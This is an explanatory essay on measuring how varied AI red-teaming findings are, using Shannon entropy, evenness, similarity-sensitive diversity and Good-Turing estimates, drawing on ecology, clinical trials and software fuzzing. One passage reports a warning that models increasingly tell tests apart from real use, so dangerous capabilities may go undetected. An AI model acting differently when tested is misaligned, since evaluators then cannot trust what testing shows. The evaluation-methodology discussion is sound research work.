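Splitting a category increases the total H by the category's share of findings times the H among its parts. This is the grouping rule, which Leinster calls the chain rule. The H among the parts is never negative, so splitting a category can't lower the total. If a category with share p splits into m equally common parts, H rises by p ln m. If all the category's findings belong to one part, H stays the same.

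In the earlier campaign of 100 findings (60, 20, 10, 5 and 5), splitting category A into four equal parts raises H from 1.158 to 1.990 and the effective number of categories from 3.18 to 7.32. Splitting category E the same way raises H only to 1.228, because E has 5% of the findings.

Splitting a category can raise or lower evenness. Both splits lengthen the list from five categories to eight, but evenness rises from 0.72 to 0.96 when A is split and falls to 0.59 when E is. Merging D and E also raises evenness, to 0.79, even though it lowers H to 1.089. A researcher who wanted a higher evenness score could therefore split the biggest category or merge the smallest ones.

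### A ranking that reverses

Suppose campaign A has 50 findings in category X and 50 in Y, while campaign B has 80 in X and 20 in Y. The table shows the effect of splitting X into smaller categories. K is the total number of categories on the list.

| How the list treats X | H, A | H, B | Evenness, A | Evenness, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Four parts: A's findings all in one, B's spread equally | 0.693 | 1.609 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
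| Two parts: both campaigns spread equally | 1.040 | 1.055 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A scores higher than B when X is one category. Splitting X into four parts raises B's H by 0.8 × ln 4, or 1.109, and leaves A's unchanged, so B then scores higher on both H and evenness. B also overtakes A on the Gini-Simpson index, rising from 0.32 to 0.80 while A stays at 0.50. B could overtake A on H even without a perfectly even spread across the four parts. If just six of its 80 X findings fell outside the main part, its H would be 0.714.

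The last row is more troubling. The two campaigns are equally varied within X, but B still moves ahead, only because it has more findings in the category that the list divides. Dividing Y into four equal parts instead would put A further ahead, 1.386 to 0.778. Whoever chooses which category to divide can therefore determine which campaign scores higher, knowing only where most of each campaign's findings are.

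Which list is better depends on how the four parts of X are related. If they are different weaknesses that need different fixes, the finer list is better because it correctly shows that A kept finding the same one. If they are versions of one weakness, such as leaks of addresses, phone numbers, emails and birthdays, the coarse list is better.

### Recounting Ruby Teaming

Evenness also depends on which categories K includes. Ruby Teaming scores 0.95 and Rainbow Teaming 0.89 when K includes all 11 listed risk categories. If K includes only the categories with successes, ten for Ruby and nine for Rainbow, the scores rise to 0.99 and 0.97, and most of Ruby's lead disappears. Under this method, campaign A would score 1.00 on the four-part list, the same as B, although A reached two categories and B reached five.

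K could also be larger. Toh and colleagues took their categories from a list of 13 by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and used the 11 that their classifier supported. If all 13 were counted and Ruby had no successes in the two that were left out, it would score 0.89, the same as Rainbow over 11.

Changing K for both methods at once can't change their order, because it divides both values of H by the same number. Regrouping the categories can. The table includes two invented groupings of Toh and colleagues' 11 categories:

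- Five groups: violence and weapons; sexual crimes and content; non-violent crimes, specialized advice, privacy and intellectual property; hate; self-harm.
- Three groups: crimes and weapons; hate, self-harm and sexual content; specialized advice, privacy and intellectual property.

| Categories counted | Evenness, Rainbow | Evenness, Ruby |
|---|---|---|
| 13 on the MLCommons list | 0.83 | 0.89 |
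| 11 tested | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Only those with successes (9 and 10) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Five groups | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Three groups | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Rainbow scores higher than Ruby with five groups. Ruby's big gains were in privacy and specialized advice, and this grouping puts both in the group that was already the largest, so the extra successes lower Ruby's score. Both groupings are defensible, and a reader who saw only one result would have no reason to suspect that the other grouping gives a different one.

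### Four expectations about a medical dictionary

Clinical researchers have a much better organized list. MedDRA, the standard dictionary for coding adverse events, is a hierarchy in which preferred terms belong to high-level terms, and those belong to high-level group terms. Paranjpe and Gore recalculated their adversity index at these three levels for the empagliflozin trial. Each arm had 150 to 200 types of event at the most detailed level, 120 to 130 at the middle level and 70 to 80 at the broadest. They set out four expectations:

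- The index falls as the level gets broader.
- Treatments keep the same ranking at every level.
- A difference that is significant at a broad level is also significant at a more detailed one.
- A difference that is not significant at a detailed level is not significant at a broader one either.

Under the grouping rule, the index can't rise as the categories get broader. Their expectation about rankings held in this trial. When they plotted the index for each arm, the lines for the three levels ran roughly parallel. But campaigns A and B show that the expectation doesn't always hold, and the trial was a fairly weak test of it because the broadest list was still nearly half as long as the most detailed one.

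The two expectations about significance are the same claim stated forwards and backwards. Paranjpe and Gore tested them with these p-values for the difference between each dose and placebo:

| MedDRA level | Metformin, 10 mg | Metformin, 25 mg | With sulphonylurea, 10 mg | With sulphonylurea, 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred term | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.039 |
| High-level term | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.457 | 0.050 |
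| High-level group term | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.258 | 0.232 |

The table fits at a 5% threshold, and Paranjpe and Gore take it as support, but their p-values are one-sided. For men on metformin, for example, they report 0.012 for a difference of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.11, where the usual two-sided test gives 0.024. Doubling the values in the table makes the 10 mg difference for metformin patients non-significant at the most detailed level (0.084) but significant at both broader ones (below 0.001, and 0.032), which is the pattern they ruled out. The pooled 10 mg result for these patients, which looked significant earlier, is also not significant on the two-sided test.

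Merging event types into groups can increase a difference in the Shannon-Wiener index. The total difference is the sum of a difference in diversity across groups and a difference in diversity within them, and merging removes the second. If the two have opposite signs, they offset each other, so removing the second makes the first easier to see.

Other methods that use these groups have the same weakness. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 methods that pool information across related events to spot possible drug reactions. It lists as a general limitation that the results depend on how researchers assign events to groups.

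### How finely AI hazard lists divide harm

AI evaluators have no equivalent of MedDRA. The MLCommons list comes closest, but *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, notes that many organizations still use their own definitions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten schemes that don't correspond to one another, ranging from three-class hate scales to policy matrices. It mapped them all onto six categories.

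Developers make categories broader or narrower for practical reasons. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups the 12 hazards in version 1.0 of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark into seven, so that each has enough training examples. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines the lists from nine datasets into 19 categories, then merges those that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, uses narrow subcategories to find varied examples but releases only the broad labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts whose developers wanted categories detailed enough to write a harmless counterpart for every kind of harmful request.

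| Source | Main categories | Finest level | Highest possible H at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* | 6 | 6 | 1.79 |
| *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* | 7 | 12 | 2.48 |
| *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* | 15 | 15 | 2.71 |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | 15 | 55 | 4.01 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 46 | 2,940 | 7.99 |

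HaloGuard has 46 main categories, but 17 are for harmless prompts, so a red team would use only 29. That is still far more than the roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open filters.

Values of H from lists this different can't be compared, and dividing by ln K to get evenness doesn't make them comparable. When a list has more categories than the campaign has findings, the number of findings limits H. A campaign with 100 findings can't have an H above ln 100, or 4.61, so its evenness over 2,940 categories can't exceed 0.58, even if every finding is of a different kind.

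For agents, the lists differ in what they classify as well as in length. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for agents, criticizes existing lists for mixing several criteria, which makes their labels overlap. If a malicious email tricks an agent into sending money, for example, one evaluator might file the finding under "prompt injection" and another under "financial loss". *ATBench* (2026) avoids this with three separate lists, of 8 sources of risk, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm. An evaluator can then calculate evenness on each list. This is useful because the ASPIRE results showed that attackers with equally varied methods can produce very unequal consequences.

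An algorithm can also find the categories. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, clustered the prompts from five benchmarks by meaning and got six groups. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly clusters separate, was 0.47, so the boundaries weren't sharp. The categories also still depend on human judgment, though less visibly, because someone has to choose the clustering method and its settings.

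### Disagreement over labels

Two lists can use the same name for different things. Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on AI security at Cisco, tested this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, under four published definitions of each category and two of their own. The definitions disagreed on 209 to 587 per 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime, but only 3 to 20 per 1,000 for hate speech. Part of that gap may come from the sample, since HarmBench has no hate speech category and most of its conversations are probably not hate speech under any definition.

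HarmBench's categories don't match any of the published lists. It splits conversations that other lists would put under non-violent crime among its categories for illegal acts, cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and copyright. By the grouping rule, sorting a varied set of findings with its categories would tend to give a higher H than sorting them with those lists.

Annotators can disagree about categories even when they share a definition. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators the same detailed rulebook for each category, but three annotators were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime, compared with 43 for harassment and 23 for hate speech. One common mistake was to file a conversation under a neighboring category, such as financial harm. Such mistakes change the categories' shares of the findings but not the total, and H depends only on the shares.

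Rare categories are especially hard to label consistently. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how organizations responded to AI incidents. One assigned three records to conflict-of-interest protections and the other assigned eight, but they agreed on only one. Their kappa for that category was 0.17, compared with 0.75 for model safety engineering. The records describe responses rather than failures, but red-team categories with a handful of findings would have the same problem.

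*What Counts as Attack Success?* showed that the choice of automated judge can change the success rate, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gives evidence that it can also change each category's share of the successes. ShieldGemma, one of its three judges, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crimes than the other two did, but more about chemical weapons, radiological weapons and explosives. Two campaigns with identical outputs could therefore get different evenness scores if they used different judges.

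A finding may also fit several categories, but H requires each finding to be counted in only one. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, lets annotators choose several categories and uses the most frequently chosen as the main one, breaking ties at random. Random tie-breaking is fair on average, but it adds some chance variation to the counts before any campaign begins.

### Fixing the list and showing more than one level

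The easiest safeguard is to fix the list of categories before the campaign. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues found general agreement on this for adverse events, and they also want the grouping to be clear and justified. Fixing the list in advance stops researchers from trying several and reporting the most flattering result, but it doesn't ensure that the list is right. If the evaluators had agreed in advance to keep X as one category, campaign A would still have scored higher because of that decision.

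A fixed list of categories also goes out of date. Because new risks appear faster than any single list can cover them, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) changes only its detailed categories and keeps the three main dimensions above them (risk source, failure mode and harm) the same everywhere, so results stay comparable at the upper level. Evaluators who have to translate between lists can follow *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, which calls such a mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement" and keeps the original label in every row so that readers can redo the mapping.

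Longer definitions reduce disagreement over labels. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, pairs of models given a one-paragraph definition disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. With the full rulebook, which runs to over 300 lines for harassment, the figure for the strongest models fell below 3. This makes the counts more repeatable, but two organizations with different rulebooks would still get different counts.

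Reporting results at two levels is more informative, and the grouping rule makes it easy because the two parts multiply when expressed as effective numbers. Campaign A has 2.00 effective categories across X and Y and 1.00 within them, for a total of 2.00. Campaign B has 1.65 across and 3.03 within, for a total of 5.00. The totals alone don't show that A divides its findings more evenly between the main categories, while B is more varied within them. If one campaign leads at both levels, the choice of level doesn't affect the ranking. The method requires a list whose fine categories fit inside the coarse ones, and HarmBench's and MLCommons' categories do not fit inside each other.

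### Counting similar categories as partly the same

All these remedies still treat any two categories as either identical or wholly different. Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a measure in 2012 that allows for degrees in between. Each pair of categories gets a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The ordinariness of category i is the average similarity between it and a finding drawn at random:

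(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

A rare category can be quite ordinary if it closely resembles a common one. The effective number then uses ordinariness where exp(H) uses the category's share:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ)

If all different categories have similarity 0, ordinariness is just the share and D is exp(H). There is a version for every other Hill number too:

D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Suppose the four parts of X have similarity s to one another and no similarity to Y. Campaign A, whose X findings are all in one part, has an effective number of 2.00 for any value of s. Campaign B has an effective number of 5 / (1 + 3s)^0.8.

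| Similarity of the parts of X | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.65 |

The top row is the fine list and the bottom row is the coarse one. B leads when s is below about 0.71. The ranking still depends on a judgment, but people can now argue about the value of s instead of whether to split X.

Small changes to the list also no longer cause large jumps in the result. In an example Leinster takes from the 2012 paper, biologists discover that a species making up 60% of a community is really two equally common species. If the two are treated as having nothing in common, exp(H) rises from 2.45 to 3.72. If their similarity is 0.9, the new measure gives 2.53.

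Accounting for similarity can also reverse rankings of real data. Leinster compares butterflies in the canopy and the lower layer of a rainforest in Ecuador. If every species counts as wholly different, the canopy has an inverse Simpson number of 3.68 and the lower layer 3.21. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus. Giving species in the same genus a similarity of 0.5 changes the figures to 2.43 and 2.84, which puts the lower layer ahead. For the measure that corresponds to exp(H), the same adjustment reduces the canopy's lead of 4.67 to 3.79 to a near tie, with both at about 3.0.

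In both examples, taking similarities between categories into account lowers the effective number, and Leinster proves that doing so can never raise it. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which adapts the measure to places in AI-generated images, incorrectly says that the ordinary Hill number, which ignores similarities, is always smaller than the similarity-sensitive one.

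The measure also changes which mix scores highest. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, imagine a pond with two very similar species of frog and one of newt. Equal shares of each species would make the pond two-thirds frog, which doesn't seem like the most diverse mix. If the frogs' similarity is 0.9 and neither resembles the newt, the mix that scores highest is about a quarter of each frog and just under half newts. Evenness has the same flaw when a hazard list contains two near-duplicate entries, such as hate speech and discrimination, because it rewards testers for putting twice as much effort into what is nearly one category.

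Assigning the similarities is difficult because every pair of categories needs one, and twelve hazards have 66 pairs while 55 subcategories have 1,485. When better data is lacking, Leinster and Meckes suggest a rough rule, such as 0.8 for species in the same genus, 0.5 for species in the same family but different genera, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator could apply the same idea to the levels of a hazard list. Leinster also gives a formula for estimating a similarity by intuition. If a campaign split equally between two categories seems to cover d kinds of failure, their similarity is 2/d − 1, so a pair that seems to cover one and a half kinds has a similarity of one third.

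Evaluators will disagree about the similarity scores, and someone could tune them to favor a campaign as easily as they could tune the list of categories. Leinster answers that leaving the scores out is also a choice, and an extreme one, because it sets every similarity to zero. That is a good answer if evaluators publish their scores before the campaign and check how much the ranking depends on them. For a short list of clearly different hazards, reporting two levels is simpler and probably enough.

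## Whether the index measures coverage

Agreeing on a list of categories settles how to sort findings, but not what the sorted counts measure. Red-teamers use "coverage" for three different things:

- the share of categories that the testers tried
- the share of categories in which the system failed
- the share of all the system's failures that the testers found

Samvelyan and colleagues used "coverage" for attempts, while the "Coverage Score" in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* counts only categories with a successful attack. Readers of a safety report probably care most about the share of a system's failures that testers found, which is also the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many failures a system has. The Shannon-Wiener index, H, uses only the counts of findings, so it can describe where the system failed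 but not what the testers tried or missed.

### Two campaigns with the same findings

Suppose two teams, led by Ivy and Omar, test two different systems. Each team makes 1,000 attempts.

| Category | Ivy's attempts | Omar's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 200 | 400 |
| Hate | 200 | 300 |
| Fraud | 200 | 200 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 100 |
| Weapons | 200 | 0 |

Both teams end up with the same findings.

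| Category | Findings, each team | Success rate, Ivy | Success rate, Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 40 | 20% | 10% |
| Hate | 30 | 15% | 10% |
| Fraud | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Self-harm | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| Weapons | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| Total | 100 | 10% | 10% |

Both campaigns have an H of 1.280, an evenness of 0.80 over the five categories, and the same overall success rate. But Ivy's team tried 200 times to get help with weapons and failed, while Omar's team never tried. Both teams therefore have zero successes in that category, which adds nothing to H in either case.

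The other four categories also mean different things in the two campaigns. A category's share of the findings depends on its number of attempts, a, and its success rate, s:

pᵢ = aᵢsᵢ / Σ aⱼsⱼ

Ivy's team made the same number of attempts in every category, so her findings show where the system is weakest. Omar's findings only show where his team spent its time, because his success rate was the same in every category. Evenness calculated over attempts would distinguish the two campaigns, at 1.00 for Ivy and 0.80 for Omar.

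### What an empty category shows

Ivy's zero is evidence that the success rate is low. If the true rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5% for attempts like hers, whereas Omar can't rule out any rate.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to published safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful responses on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%. Such a result is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones, which include many of the worst. It raises the odds that a model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but raises the odds of 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

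The attempts also have to be independent, but prompts that share a template are not. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one. Ivy's 200 attempts would then count as about 59, and her upper limit would rise from 1.5% to roughly 5%.

When a skilled attacker adapts each prompt to the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Still, if a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that when the rate in question is 0.1%. But if the campaign would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence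 either way. To find out how often a campaign catches unsafe models, evaluators have to run it against a model known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

More attempts may not help if the model behaves differently during tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

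### A broad search or a weak system

A high index can mean that the testers searched broadly or that the system is weak in many places. Suppose Ivy's team makes the same 200 attempts per category against two more systems. The first fails 20% of the time in every category, so the campaign's evenness is 1. The second fails 20% of the time on privacy and never in any other category, so the campaign's evenness is 0. The team searched equally broadly both times, so the difference in evenness comes entirely from the systems. Grading the team by evenness would reward it for testing the weaker system.

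The index also doesn't reflect how often the system fails. If the developer of Ivy's original system removes nine-tenths of the failures in every category, success rates fall from 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% to 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%, and the same 1,000 attempts now produce about 4, 3, 2 and 1 findings. Each category's share of the findings is unchanged, so H is still 1.280. If the developer instead fixes privacy, hate and fraud completely and leaves self-harm alone, the number of findings also falls by 90%, but all ten that remain are in one category. H drops to zero, which makes the campaign look as narrow as possible.

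Software testers have distinguished more carefully between the program under test and the testing campaign. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats evenness as a property of the program. He describes the campaign by the share of program behaviors found so far and the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. He uses evenness to choose a testing tool. If a few behaviors dominate, random testing will keep hitting them, and a systematic search may work better.

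Evenness over findings is easier to defend when two attackers make the same number of attempts in each category against the same system. Any difference in evenness must then come from the attackers or from chance. Toh and colleagues' comparison of Ruby and Rainbow Teaming came close to this, with ten prompts per category for each method. But the result only shows how evenly each method succeeded and doesn't measure how much of the system's weakness it found.

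### Steering the attempts

Evaluators who want even coverage can write instructions that spread attempts evenly. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this for human red-teamers at Google. They worried that people who choose their own attacks drift toward familiar or easy weaknesses, and that hiring more people just produces more of the same attacks.

In STAR, a program writes the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values. The template has up to five settings: the safety rule to test, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, the topic (which the red-teamer picks) and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. Two other people judged each conversation, and a third stepped in if they disagreed strongly.

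Attempts were spread fairly evenly over race, gender and combinations of the two, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. These three groups differed because Weidinger and colleagues wanted members of each group to judge the attacks on that group, and could not recruit enough of their members.

The even spread made it possible to compare failure rates between groups. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but some combinations of race and gender did make a difference. For example, it produced more stereotypes about women of color than about white men. In a campaign that let people choose their targets, a difference in the number of findings could just reflect which groups they had targeted more often.

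The evidence that STAR covers a wider range of topics is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues sorted its conversations into 20 topic clusters, together with those from two earlier, more open-ended efforts, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker convention. They also included conversations that real users had flagged because the model behaved badly. They compared the spread by eye but published the number of conversations in each cluster, which is enough to calculate evenness.

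| Source of conversations | Evenness over 20 clusters | Effective number of clusters | Share in "advice, recommendation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.76 | 9.8 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 0.79 | 10.7 | 0.5% |
| DEF CON | 0.85 | 12.7 | 0.4% |
| Flagged by users | 0.81 | 11.4 | 30.1% |

STAR has the lowest evenness of the four, with two clusters about gender and race bias holding 42% of its conversations. Its instructions deliberately concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes, so the low evenness isn't a failure. However, it counts against Weidinger and colleagues' suggestion that open-ended instructions give no broader coverage than structured ones.

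The last column matters more. Nearly a third of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, a topic the red-teamers hardly touched. The DEF CON conversations and the flagged conversations have similar evenness but mostly cover different topics. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three efforts fully overlaps with real-world failures. Part of the reason may be that STAR's red-teamers could not upload documents, although ordinary users sometimes can.

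Controlling attempts also requires many conversations, because each combination of settings needs its own set. Comparing every combination of 11 harms and six demographic groups, with 100 conversations for each, would take 6,600. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five settings because people can only keep so many instructions in mind, and they warn that tight instructions may hinder experts.

Automated attackers don't have that limit, and Hu and colleagues spread attempts evenly by using a fixed number of prompts per safety policy. Other automated work has focused on the variety of successes. *RedTopic* (2025) found that existing methods with higher success rates tended to cover fewer topics. Its own method found, on average, 50% more distinct topics with vulnerabilities in 100 interactions. However, a topic without a success could still be either safe or untried. Evaluators using Kaur's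 reporting template would resolve this by publishing the number of independent trials and failures for every harm category.

### Small samples make H too low

As with adverse events, H tends to be too low when there are few findings, both because rare types are missing and because chance makes the counts uneven. If a system fails equally often in 11 categories, 100 findings will almost never split equally among them, and any unequal split lowers H.

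The size of the error follows from the shape of −p ln p. The curve bends downward, with a second derivative of −1/p, and the variance of an observed share is p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of findings. The average loss for one category is half the bend times the variance, or (1 − p)/(2N). Adding up the losses over K categories gives

average shortfall in H ≈ (K − 1) / (2N)

Here K is the number of categories in which the system can fail. With 11 categories and 100 findings, the shortfall is 10/200, or 0.05, which lowers evenness by about 0.02. The shortfall is 0.10 with 50 findings and 0.01 with 500, so the smaller campaign would score about 0.04 lower on evenness than the larger one against the same system. Missing one of the 11 categories would lower evenness by about the same amount.

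The same bias applies when the developer removes nine-tenths of the failures in Ivy's system. With four live categories, the expected shortfall is 0.015 for 100 findings and about 0.15 for ten. On average, the measured index would fall after the repair only because there were fewer findings to count.

Evaluators can add the shortfall back only if they know K. If they use the number of categories with findings instead, they leave out any live category the testers missed. The formula also works only when findings greatly outnumber categories, so it doesn't help with a list of hundreds of narrow categories.

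### Estimating what nobody has found

The number of kinds of failure that turned up only once gives a clue to how many are still missing. Suppose Ivy's team sorts its 100 findings by specific weakness instead of by broad category and gets 25 types, 12 of which appear once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is

U = f₁ / n = 12 / 100 = 12%

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of findings. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it.

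The estimate works because each of the 100 findings can be treated as if it came after the other 99. Its type would then be new only if that type appears once in the 100. This is true of 12 findings, so the next finding has roughly a 12% chance of being a new type. Since the 100 findings took 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 1.2%.

The other 88% is called sample coverage, and it is easy to misread. It means that about 88% of future findings would be of known types, not that the team has found 88% of the types. A companion formula, Chao1, gives a lower estimate for the total number of types. It also uses f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 6, then

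S = 25 + (99/100) × 12² / (2 × 6) ≈ 37

So the team may have found only about two-thirds of the types, or fewer. The missing types are rare, which is why they make up only 12% of expected findings. Rare failures can still be severe, so an evaluator needs both figures.

Unlike H, the Good-Turing estimate depends on the amount of testing. If the team had ten times as many findings of every type, no type would have appeared only once, and the estimate would fall from 12% to zero. But the method needs narrow, open-ended types. None of the five broad categories in the first worked example appeared only once, so the estimate there is zero no matter how many weaknesses remain undiscovered within them.

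A sample of 100 is also small for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the estimate's error that holds whatever the types and their frequencies. At 95% confidence, the bound is 52 percentage points for 100 independent draws and about five points for 10,000. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. Böhme cites a result that puts them below about ten points for 100 draws.

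### From rainforests to software

Böhme brought these estimators into software testing for use with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme treats each input as an organism and each path through the program's code as a species. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug must also belong to an undiscovered species, provided that the fuzzer recognizes the bug. So if no bug has turned up, the chance that the next input triggers one is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species.

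He illustrates this with an image-processing library. No crash occurred in the first day, which by itself says little about whether to continue.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance of a new path per input | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

At 12 hours, a new path was expected about every 142,000 inputs, so continuing was worthwhile. At 24 hours, finding another was expected to take about 1.3 million inputs. Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The estimated chance of finding a new path was similar across the ten campaigns on each program but differed enormously between programs.

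Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. For the program libxml2, the average figures at six hours implied a total of about 8,850 paths. After 800 hours, the campaigns had found 10,846 on average, and the number was still rising. The shortfall is consistent with Chao1's role as a lower estimate, but an evaluator who took 8,850 as the true total would have stopped too early.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that Good-Turing can greatly overestimate the remaining risk when one input reaches many pieces of code at once. In their example, the first input reaches 23 pieces, each seen once, so the formula gives a "probability" of 23. They instead count the inputs that reach code seen only once, rather than the pieces of code. This reduced the median error to a fifth of Good-Turing's. Red-teamers would need the same correction if they let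 one response count as several kinds of failure.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, planned two checks on estimates of maximum coverage. One uses artificial programs with known answers. The other tests whether the estimate for a real program stays the same when researchers group the inputs into, for example, 60-minute blocks instead of 15-minute ones. The block length is arbitrary, so it should not affect the estimate. A red team could run a similar check by grouping its attempts by day and then by week.

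### Why red-teaming breaks the sampling assumption

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each draw is independent and that the chance of each type stays the same. Red-teamers violate both assumptions on purpose. Suppose Ivy's team follows up each of its 12 once-seen types and reproduces nine of them. With 109 findings and three once-seen types, the estimate falls from 12% to 2.8%, although the team has learned nothing about what it missed. If the team instead discards repeats, all 25 types appear once and the estimate is 100%.

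Real attackers differ in this way. One of ASPIRE's two stripped-down versions only followed up leads, which would push the estimate down, and the other only looked for new kinds of weakness, which would push it up.

Böhme's framework allows a fuzzer to favor certain inputs as long as this bias stays fixed, just as a light trap catches some insects more readily than others. The estimate then describes only what that fuzzer can reach. Böhme says the framework does not apply to tools that try to find a new path with every input.

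Many fuzzers fall between these cases because they learn from earlier inputs. In the image-library campaign, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 just before hour six, then rose to nearly 5,000 by hour 12. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and propose estimators that allow for it. Böhme expects the bias to fade in a long campaign because the fuzzer makes fewer discoveries to learn from. One proposed sign that it has faded is that the number of pieces of code that have appeared once equals the number that have appeared twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out to test this sign in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*.

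There is less reason to expect the bias to fade in red-teaming. A person can think of a new approach after weeks without a discovery, and the next red team may use methods that the last one never considered. A low estimate would then mean only that one approach had stopped finding new weaknesses, and the system could still have many left.

Researchers already apply these estimators to language models for other purposes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) samples several answers to a question and estimates how many different meanings the model could produce. A sample of ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four and some are much more common than others. The paper therefore uses Good-Turing to correct entropy for unseen meanings, and the same correction would suit H in a small campaign. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*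 uses the share of facts that appear once in the training data to study errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) comes closer to measuring coverage. It estimates how often a machine-learning system in use will meet situations with too little data behind them, whether those situations were seen a few times or never. Red-teamers could similarly set a minimum number of attempts per category and treat a category with only three as a blind spot.

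None of these papers estimates undiscovered red-team failures. To do that properly, a team could set aside part of its budget for prompts drawn at random from a fixed pool and apply the Good-Turing estimator only to those results. The estimate would cover only failures that such prompts can trigger, but the team could follow up leads in the rest of the campaign without distorting the estimate.

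## Whether the index can be made to register severity

Even if a team has agreed on its categories, spread its attempts evenly and found enough failures for a reliable count, its Shannon-Wiener index, H, does not register severity. Rearranging the same shares among the categories leaves H unchanged, so it can be the same whether the most severe category holds most of the findings or almost none. Mathematicians and ecologists have proposed several ways to include value or importance in such measures, but most give misleading results when importance means severity.

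### Exchanging two categories

The proof is short. Write f(p) for −p ln p, so that

H = f(p₁) + f(p₂) + … + f(p_K)

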